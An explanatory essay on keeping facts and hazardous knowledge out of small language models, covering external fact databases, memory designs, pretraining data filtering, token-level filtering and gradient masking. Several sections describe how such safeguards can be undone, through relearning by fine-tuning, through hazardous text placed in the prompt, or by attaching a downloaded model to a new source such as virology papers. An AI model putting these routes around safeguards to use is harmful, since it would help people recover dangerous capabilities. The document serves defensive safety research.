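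With the database, the developer of the hypothetical phone assistant could add the warning about the painkiller and the blood thinner as a single entry, and the model could use it at once. The update would require no training and leave the parameters unchanged, so it couldn't overwrite older dosages or weaken refusals.

### Deleting an entry

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The forget set contained 5% of the data, equivalent to all the questions about ten authors. For this test they started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. They deleted the entries for the forget set and compared the model with one trained only on the retain set.

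The two models did not differ significantly in a statistical test of how they handled the forgotten questions, and the altered model did as well as before on everything else. NPO, a leading method that makes a model forget by changing its parameters, reduced the model's general performance.

The experiment was easier than removing knowledge from an ordinary model. It used invented authors, so Llama can't have read about them before, and the training kept their details out of the loss from the start. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can keep new facts mostly out of the parameters, so that deleting them from the database is enough, but not that a developer can move an existing model's knowledge into a database and then delete it. A p-value above the usual significance threshold means only that the statistical test didn't detect a difference.

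Deletion gets harder as the database grows. *Co-LMLM*, a later version by Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), stores short passages instead of three-part entries. A Wikipedia index has about 240 million passages, and one that also covers general web pages has 2.2 billion. Every marked passage gets its own entry, so a fact that appears on a thousand pages may have a thousand entries in different words, and the developer has to find them all to delete it.

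### What remains in the parameters

If the model had stored no facts, it should do badly with the database switched off. Without the database, the 382-million-parameter model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments fell to 12.8% on FactScore, just below the standard model's 14.0%. On T-REx, a test of completing short factual statements, it scored 38.5%, still about three-quarters of the standard model's 52.0%.

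Feldman and colleagues repeated the check on more tests with a model of 360 million parameters.

| Test | Standard model (%) | With database (%) | Database off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

The database supplies most of the correct answers on TriviaQA and PopQA. But with the database off, the model still did almost as well as the standard model on both, because the standard model had learned so few of these facts that the new training had little to keep out. A better test is a similar model trained on much more web text, which scored 9.2% on TriviaQA with the database off, about half of the standard model's 18.6%.

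A model can answer correctly without having stored the fact. One statement in T-REx describes Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, as an Indian "actor", and a model gets credit if that word is among the first five it produces. A model that guesses well will get some of these right. FactScore can also be misleading, because it measures the share of claims that are true, so a model that makes vaguer claims can score higher without knowing more. This may be why Feldman and colleagues' model did better than the standard one even without its database.

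Some facts still remain in the model's parameters, though, because the software can hide only the facts that have been labelled. Ujváry and colleagues labelled two articles by hand and found that Zhao and colleagues' labels covered only 33% and 51% of the factual tokens. That is a tiny sample, and Ujváry and colleagues were defending a rival method. Even so, a model can learn unlabelled facts as usual, and deleting a database entry won't remove them from the model. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the parameters.

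A developer who deletes a database entry for legal or safety reasons should test the model with the database off. A relearning test would be stricter.

### Fetching parameters instead of text

A model can also fetch extra parameters from a large store. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), from Apple, combines a small model that is always active with a bank of memory parameters arranged in levels. The first level has 16 blocks, the second 16² = 256, and so on. For each input, the model uses one block from each level. If s₁ to s₄ are the block sizes at four levels, the number of parameters is

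fetched for one input: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

stored in the bank: 16s₁ + 16²s₂ + 16³s₃ + 16⁴s₄

With a million parameters in every block, the model fetches only 4 million at a time from a bank of about 70 billion.

This design addresses the forgetting that Huang and colleagues found in small models, where frequent examples overwrite what a model learned from rare ones. Training updates a level-four block only 1/65,536 as often as it updates the main model, and uses similar texts each time. An article about a rare disease might therefore share its deepest block with other medical articles, but not with football reports. The first level is trained on much more varied text and tends to learn common knowledge. Performance rose steadily with the size of the bank, as one would expect if the deeper levels store rare facts.

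*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a different kind of memory called Engram, developed by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University. Engram looks up stored numbers for N-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens such as "New York City". An ordinary model uses several layers to work out that these words name one place, whereas Engram retrieves a ready-made representation in a single step, leaving the early layers free for other work. The developers found that a model does best with a balance between such memory and ordinary computation. A version with 27 billion parameters outperformed a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used the same amount of computation.

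The tokens alone determine which entry Engram looks up, so the computer can start loading it from ordinary memory before the model reaches the layer that uses it. The developers report "negligible overhead". This could help on phones, where fast memory is scarce, although a model of 27 billion parameters is well above the usual limit for a small model.

Both designs add parameters instead of saving space within the existing budget. Their memories are also lists of numbers that nobody can read. Feldman and colleagues point out that an owner can't directly inspect or edit memories of Engram's type. To correct a dosage, the developer would have to train the memory parameters again.

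### Delay, storage and privacy

Each call to an outside source delays the answer. At LaCy's call rate of 22%, a 200-token answer needs about 44 calls. If each network round trip takes a twentieth of a second, the calls add more than two seconds, plus the time the larger model needs. Zhao and colleagues' model also takes time to write out each query. Feldman and colleagues reduce this to one extra step per lookup by searching with the model's internal numbers instead of words.

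A developer can avoid the network by keeping the database on the device, but the database may be far larger than the model. Feldman and colleagues seem to use 96 bytes for each search key at their strongest compression setting. The keys for Wikipedia alone would then take about 23 gigabytes, and those for the larger index about 210 gigabytes, while the model needs 0.7 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A phone could hold a small database on one subject, such as medicines, but not an index of the web.

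If the source is on a company's server, the user's questions leave the phone. LaCy sends the whole prompt and everything the model has written so far with each call. Someone who asks whether an antidepressant is safe in pregnancy would reveal both the antidepressant and the pregnancy, even if the small model could have written most of the answer alone. A database query such as (sertraline, safety in pregnancy) reveals less, but still a good deal. Choosing a small model to keep conversations private makes little sense if it has to call a server for every fact.

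### Depending on the source

A model that relies on an outside source for facts also becomes less useful when that source is unavailable. In the test with more web text, Feldman and colleagues' model without its database was right on TriviaQA half as often as a standard model. The developer of an assistant that must give first-aid advice without a signal should also train the most important facts into its parameters.

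Even with a working source, the model has to know when to look something up and what to look for. Forcing Feldman and colleagues' model to do a lookup before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so it had often failed to do one when it should have. Most of the remaining errors they examined on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong passage. In questions about medicines, retrieving a passage about a drug with a similar name could be worse than finding nothing.

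The source may also be wrong, or someone may tamper with it. One false entry can mislead every user immediately, though correcting it can also help them all. Errors are much easier to trace in a database than in a model's parameters. Each passage in Feldman and colleagues' index points to the document it came from, so an investigator can find out where a wrong answer started.

### Hazardous facts through lookup

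Keeping a hazardous fact out of the parameters achieves little if the model can look it up. The developer also has to control the source, by removing dangerous entries or refusing certain queries. This is possible when the source is a database on a server, and failed lookups could alert the operator to someone searching for forbidden material.

Calls to a larger model are harder to control. In LaCy, each call requests one token to continue a text. A model that would refuse to explain how to make a poison might still supply the name of one ingredient in the middle of a sentence that another model started. The operator could check the full text at every call, but this requires reading the user's conversation, which a private assistant is supposed to prevent.

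These controls also fail if someone downloads the small model and connects it to their own source. Feldman and colleagues can index a new collection of text without retraining the model, by marking the facts in the text and running it through the model once. A hospital could easily add its treatment guidelines this way, but someone else could as easily add a library of virology papers. They would still have to obtain the papers, but the model has already learned how to find and use their contents.

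Delegation may not keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues' database holds three-part facts, and LaCy delegates mainly names, numbers and nouns. A laboratory method also includes the order of the steps, the reasons for them and the signs that something has gone wrong. A model trained on a description of the method might learn to look up the temperature but still store much of the procedure in its parameters.

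## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data

A developer who wants to keep a laboratory method out of a model's parameters can remove the texts that describe it before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about hazardous biology. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps of further training usually undid safeguards added to a finished model.

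They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as viral genetics and the history of bioweapons. The questions are harmless in themselves and cover background knowledge related to biological threats, so a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Two stages of filtering

The filter begins with a keyword search. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers close to the subjects of the test. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further checks, and about 92% of the web documents passed this way.

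A small classifier called ModernBERT-Large can then examine the documents that the search flagged. It reads each document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is hazardous. The researchers removed a document if the estimate for any chunk exceeded 1.05%. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model.

The "strong filter" skips the classifier and deletes everything the keyword search flags. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main training stage, which used 500 billion tokens of web text. It removed 9.36% from the final stage, which used 50 billion tokens and included more scientific papers and worked examples. The "weak filter" works the same way in the main stage but uses the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so the filtered models trained on a little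 of their remaining text twice.

### How much harmless text a filter removes

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Suppose a collection of 10,000 web pages contains 100 hazardous ones. A filter that removes 98 of them has a recall of 98%. If it also removes 125 harmless pages, its precision is 98 out of 223, or 44%.

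The keyword search had this recall and precision on a test set of 30,330 documents, 36% of which were hazardous. Hazardous pages are much rarer on the web, so a larger share of the pages the search flags there are harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to classify about 75,000 flagged web documents, it labeled only about 11% as hazardous. At that precision, removing the 98 hazardous pages in the example would also remove about 760 harmless ones.

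The main training stage had about 410 million documents, and the strong filter removed about 34.5 million of them. If the filter's precision was 44%, about 19 million of the removed documents were harmless. If it was 11%, about 31 million were, or 7.5% of the collection. The estimate of 31 million is probably more accurate, although it relies on one model's judgement. Nobody measured the filter's recall on the web text itself.

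Even the weak filter removed papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B and a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics, all of which the developer of the hypothetical phone assistant would want to keep. It also removed less useful text, such as a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. The researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and expect better classifiers to make fewer such mistakes.

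### What the filtered models knew

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. Three larger models also picked the right answer to 405 of the questions without seeing the question. The researchers dropped these and kept the remaining 868 as a more reliable multiple-choice test. In a second test, the model sees only the question, and software calculates how likely the model finds each answer separately. The model can't compare the options, so guessing by elimination is harder.

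| Test | Unfiltered (%) | Strong filter (%) | Weak filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

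The filtered models fell to about the chance level of 25% when the answers were scored separately, but stayed 9 or 10 points above it on multiple choice, too large a margin to be luck on 868 questions. The models may have retained some knowledge, or, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, they may have used clues in the answer options. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

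Filtering hardly changed general ability. However, the researchers' separate test of harmless biology covered only high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the hazardous questions, so the test could miss damage to knowledge of the areas of medicine closest to the hazardous material.

### Retraining on the missing material

To test relearning, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of papers about hazardous topics, over 10,000 steps. The University of Oxford (2025) describes this material as up to 25,000 papers on subjects such as virology and bioweapons. The filtered models resisted the retraining more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text.

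Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident, but it wouldn't teach a filtered model the hazardous knowledge left out of its training data.

This durability is expected, because a well-filtered model is close to one that never saw the material. But teaching it the material almost from scratch may not take long. The retraining used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good material, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That sum also covers other subjects and question writing, so it is only a rough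 guide to the cost of such material.

### Hazardous information in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, since filtering had left their reading comprehension and general knowledge of biology intact.

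Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

The researchers point out that a person who can find a document can also read it, which limits how much the model adds. The model might still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining information from several, but questions about single abstracts don't measure this. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use the same ability by training the model on filtered data and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

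The researchers also tried to strengthen filtering by adding biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. This had no clear benefit and often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained with and without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and examples of compliance in the prompt made it comply more easily than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a tendency to comply or insult doesn't depend on any particular document.

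### Removing single tokens

Deleting whole documents also discards harmless text, which often appears on the same page as harmful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They wanted a model that knows no medicine but still knows biology.

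One article in the training data describes a greenhouse that grows vegetables in water and mentions in passing that sterile conditions reduce the risk of salmonella. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the medical phrase. The document classifier flagged 18% of the training documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so the document filter kept many documents with medical content.

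To label tokens, the researchers used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, into thousands of features. Another language model picked out about 600 features related to medicine. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of them, and the label can spread to neighbouring tokens, so it covers all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word. Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire training text would take too much compute, so they used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads the text in both directions because the words on either side help distinguish a "virus" that infects people from one that infects computers. Labelling errors weaken the filter, a problem that knowledge localization is meant to reduce.

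Rathi and Radford treated the medical tokens in two ways. Both leave these tokens out of the training loss:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if the token is medical and 1 if it isn't. With masking, the medical tokens stay in the text as context. If a sentence reads "The nurse gave him penicillin and went home", the model isn't trained to predict "penicillin", but it sees the word when it predicts "and went home". With removal, it sees a blank placeholder instead. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model can still learn something about a medical word from what follows it.

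Researchers compared token filtering with document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, varying the filters' strictness to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods raised the loss on medical text by the same amount, token filtering harmed performance on biology less.

The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Token filtering reduced the share of correct answers to common health questions by a factor of 10 in one part of the paper and up to 20 in another. Document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with masking answered that the causes were bullying and social media. Removing a subject from the training data can therefore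 leave a model that gives confident but nonsensical answers about it, unless the developer also trains the model to abstain.

### Larger models and longer training

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a slowdown. They measure a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

compute used by the filtered model / compute needed without filtering

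At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The exact figure for token removal is uncertain. The smallest model in the main series used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest, so the estimate appears to be extrapolated beyond the models that were trained.

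The slowdown was greater in larger models because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster with size than filtered models did. A very small model has less medical knowledge to lose. Strict filtering may still harm small models more, because larger ones are better at learning a subject from the harmless text that remains.

Commercial small models may behave differently. Rathi and Radford trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute but is a tiny fraction of what LFM3-1.7B had. Much longer training gives a model more chances to learn from passages the filter missed. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn from only a few such passages, so the benefit of size could eventually reverse.

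Relearning tests measured how much medical text a model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. The tests compared filtering against RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, masking 3 times as many and document filtering 1.5 times as many. But for all the methods, relearning took a smaller share of the original training compute as the models grew.

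Document filtering's poor result contrasts with O'Brien and colleagues' finding. Medicine is a much broader subject than hazardous virology and appears in most of the training documents, so a document filter leaves more of it behind. The two groups also used different unlearning methods and measured recovery differently, so their factors of 1.5 and more than 10 aren't directly comparable.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering only after 40% of training was about one-tenth as effective as filtering from the start. Cleaning only the later data therefore loses most of the benefit.

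### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model trained on filtered data may know too little about a dangerous subject to recognize it and refuse to discuss it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

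The researchers think that token removal makes refusal easier because the model only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. But that distinction gives the model little basis for telling topics apart within the missing subject. In a separate test, models trained with token filtering were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Removing both topics would therefore be a poor solution for a developer who wants an assistant to explain safe doses but refuse questions about poisoning, because the assistant has to tell the two apart.

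### What developers disclose

Developers' own evidence is more limited. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes experiments in removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance, while preserving useful abilities. This seems to mean that the model's margin over random guessing shrank by a third, which is useful but leaves much of the hazardous knowledge in place. For example, a model that scored 40% on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, would fall to 35%.

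OpenAI reported filtering the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study, no developer who reports such filtering has described the method, the amount of data removed and the effect on the model's capabilities. Google DeepMind's disclosures about filtering Gemma 4's data don't show how much hazardous biology the models learned. In 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as a safety measure, but this doesn't show how well any particular model's data was filtered. Someone choosing a small open-weight model would need to know the filter's precision and recall, and ideally the results of a relearning test.

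### Freed capacity or extra training

As with Phi-3, any improvement in a filtered model's other knowledge could come from freed capacity or from extra training on the remaining text. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment can't separate these explanations, because they replaced the deleted text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. Their filtered models therefore received more training on harmless material.

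The improvement is also small. The weak filter raised the average score on the four general tests from 56.1% to 57.9%, and nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 51.9% instead of 47.1%, and using the higher score would remove most of the gain.

The unfiltered model probably hadn't run out of capacity either. It scored 43% on the harder multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, while OLMo 2 7B, an Ai2 model of about the same size, scored 58%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute such gaps to the other models' much longer training and better-tuned settings. If their model still had room to learn, freeing some of its capacity would make little difference.

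Rathi and Radford's masking experiment is closer to a proper test of whether removing medical knowledge frees capacity for other subjects, because the masked model can read the same documents as the unfiltered one but isn't trained to predict the medical tokens. If learning those tokens had been using capacity that would have helped with other subjects, masking should have improved performance on those subjects. Rathi and Radford report no improvement. But their models were trained too briefly to fill their capacity, and losing medical knowledge may have hurt performance in biology enough to hide a small benefit.

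A better experiment would train one small model on all the text and another on the filtered text without replacing what was removed. Both would then train on the harmless documents equally often. If the filtered model did better on harmless subjects, extra training on them couldn't be the reason. The cause could be freed capacity or less of the overwriting that Huang and colleagues found in small models. Training both for much longer would help distinguish a lasting shortage of capacity from slow learning, and repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether the benefit is largest in the smallest models.

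## Confining hazardous knowledge to removable parameters

A model learns from any hazardous text that a data filter misses. Knowledge localization is meant to limit the resulting harm. The developer keeps the hazardous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to parameters that can be deleted before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, Selective Gradient Masking, on models with up to 254 million parameters.

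### Controlling where a model learns

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) had developed the general idea. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. Gradient Routing blocks parts of this calculation, depending on the training text, but the model still uses all its parameters to make the prediction.

In one demonstration, the researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and reserved one of the many numbers that each layer passes to the next. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked learning through all the other numbers in 13 of the 20 layers. After training, the reserved number was most closely associated with "California", but also with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had applied this restriction only to "California". They call this absorption,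 because the reserved part takes in related material that nobody labelled.

The researchers then tried to remove what a 28-million-parameter model, trained on children's stories, had learned from stories that mention trees or forests. When some of those stories had no label, Gradient Routing removed more than filtering did. But the more text the researchers routed, the worse the model became at other stories.

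Deletion did even more damage in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to reserved parameters. Deleting these parameters raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. Some of the effect was therefore specific to biology, but most of the initial damage was general.

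### How Selective Gradient Masking works

Before training, the developer reserves part of every layer. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP made up of hidden units. In their largest model, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each of the 16 layers. These reserved parts contain about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model. The remaining parameters, including the embeddings, are for general knowledge.

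During training, the software treats each text according to its label.

| Training text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled harmless | All except reserved | All except reserved |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For a text labelled hazardous, the software calculates changes for every parameter but discards those to the general parameters. For a text labelled harmless, it sets the reserved parameters to zero while the model makes its prediction, so the model regularly practises working without them. Unlabelled texts, which can make up most of the data, go through ordinary training. In the two main experiments, 75% and 90% of the harmless text had no label.

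After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently. Anyone who downloads the model gets only what the other parameters have learned.

The main difference between Selective Gradient Masking and Gradient Routing is that Selective Gradient Masking lets the learning signal pass through the whole model and discards the unwanted changes at the end. Cloud and colleagues' version of Gradient Routing blocks the signal as it passes back through activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for a text. This keeps the signal from reaching earlier layers, so it also distorts the learning of parameters that should change. Hazardous text can still change some general parameters, such as those that combine the output of the hidden units.

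Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods on Wikipedia text and found the original version of Gradient Routing much less efficient. Its final loss, on both biology and other subjects, was about the same as the loss a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through training.

### Why missed texts still reach the reserved part

Cloud and colleagues explain absorption in three steps. First, a set of labelled articles, for example a few hundred about viruses, trains the reserved parameters to recognize the subject. Second, when the model trains on an unlabelled article about influenza, the reserved parameters are active and help predict its words. Third, because the remaining error is smaller, the general parameters receive a weaker training signal to learn the same material.

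An earlier design, DEMix, supports this explanation. It sends each text through only one of several blocks, so the block for tree stories can't help with unlabelled tree stories. Absorption did not occur in DEMix, and deleting that block was useless unless every tree story had a label.

Shilov and colleagues looked for direct evidence of absorption by measuring how strongly different texts would change different parameters. They used a model whose reserved parameters held Spanish and whose other parameters held English, and switched off all masking. For each text, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters it would change. Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved parameters than English text did, as expected if absorption had occurred.

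The evidence for the general parameters is weaker, because Spanish and English changed them by similar amounts. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. They also trained this model with perfect labels, so the measurements show that it keeps storing Spanish in the reserved parameters once it has learned to do so, but not how well it learns this when many labels are missing.

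### Measuring leakage between two languages

Shilov and colleagues used a bilingual experiment to measure how much of the knowledge meant for the reserved parameters ends up elsewhere in the model. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of short children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation. They wanted to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish and keep its English. They left a varying share of the Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate a filter that fails to catch some of the data it targets.

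Whenever any Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model ended up worse at Spanish than a model trained on filtered data, so masking removed Spanish more completely. The masked model was also slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

The researchers define leakage by comparison with ordinary training:

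leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without protection. After its removable parameters were deleted, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. A filter that missed the same 144 million tokens would have a leakage of 1 by definition. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

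These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model give Spanish words very low probabilities, even if it could still use them after a small adjustment. The researchers corrected for this in the main comparison by training one extra number for each token in the vocabulary, but not when they measured leakage. Part of the high loss may therefore reflect suppressed words rather than missing knowledge.

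Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English. The researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random, so these resembled the labelled ones. A real filter is more likely to miss a particular kind of text, such as papers that describe a dangerous method in unfamiliar terms. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) distinguishes such systematic errors from random ones and studies them in reinforcement learning, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. However, it concerns unwanted behaviour, and absorption may work differently for scientific facts.

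### More leakage in smaller models

Across four model sizes from 8 million to 64 million parameters, leakage was higher in smaller models at every share of unlabelled Spanish. This was true even though the smaller models reserved a larger fraction of their hidden units. Each model reserved the same number, which was 1/8 of the hidden units in the smallest model and 1/32 in the largest.

One possible reason is interference. Huang and colleagues found that unrelated text changes the same neurons more often in small models, and unlabelled Spanish might likewise disturb more of the general parameters when there are fewer of them. But Shilov and colleagues also trained the larger models for longer, with the largest taking over eight times as many steps as the smallest, so the trend could come from size, training time or both.

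The trend suggests that leakage would be even lower in a model with a billion parameters, but that localization may tolerate fewer labelling errors in the very small models that run on watches or simple sensors. Nobody has measured either case, and commercial models train on far more text per parameter than the models in this experiment.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Biology is harder to isolate than Spanish because it overlaps with medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They identified biology articles by Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, and these articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. They added no labelling errors of their own, but articles with other labels can still contain plenty of biology.

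The researchers compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict one also removed those labelled as medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment.

To make the losses easier to compare, they trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

loss = α × C^(−β)

where C is the compute used for training, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each subject. The curve converts any loss into the amount of compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. A compute penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would get there with 38% less compute. A negative penalty means that the treated model did better than an ordinary one.

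| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | Culture, geography and history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. At any given loss on the other subjects, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. This high loss was spread over many biology words rather than coming from a few terms the model could no longer produce. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed military history and warfare.

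The paper reports the penalty on general knowledge as 5% in the main results and the detailed breakdown, but as 6% in the introduction and in a closing comment on compute. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, which doesn't affect the comparison. The 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects matters much more for a medical assistant.

Weak filtering seems the better choice in this experiment because it removed nearly as much biology knowledge as masking, did little harm to medical knowledge and improved general knowledge. The case for masking depends on how much the remaining biology knowledge matters. An ordinary model would need about 5% of the full compute to match the weakly filtered model on biology, but only 1% to match the masked one. Shilov and colleagues argue that very capable models may learn dangerous skills from the few texts a filter misses, which would make such a difference more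 important.

The experiment can't confirm this, because the models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of hazardous knowledge. The researchers measured only loss, using biology as a proxy for hazardous material. Biology was also probably more common in their data than dangerous methods are on the web, and rarer material would give the reserved parameters fewer labelled examples to learn from.

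### How quickly biology comes back

For the relearning test, the researchers trained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model. They also tested the unlearning method RMU.

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
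| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model needed seven times as much biology text to relearn the subject as the model treated with RMU. This was about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training data, which suggests that most of the knowledge was absent from the remaining parameters.

A model that is worse at everything may also relearn more slowly. To account for this, the comparison used filtered models from earlier in their training, when they were no better than the masked model on general subjects. In this comparison, the masked model resisted retraining about as well as the weakly filtered one, but not clearly better. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was easy to recover.

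Like filtered models, masked models can probably still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues also expect this weakness.

### Why filtering improved general knowledge

Both filters improved the model's general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to extra training on other subjects. They trained every model for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more non-biology data. The improvement is therefore not clear evidence that removing biology freed capacity for other subjects.

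The weak filter removes 3.7% of the tokens but leaves the training time unchanged, so each remaining subject gets 1 / (1 − 0.037) = 1.038 times as much training. This alone should give a benefit of about 4%, less than the measured 10%. The rest might come from freed capacity or from less interference between subjects. It might also be an error in converting loss to compute, since the curve is based on only four models and a small change in loss can correspond to a large change in compute. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

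The masked model is a better comparison because it trained on as much non-biology text as the unfiltered model, but text labelled as biology did not update its general parameters. Its general knowledge was slightly worse than the unfiltered model's, whereas it should have been better if biology had been crowding out other subjects.

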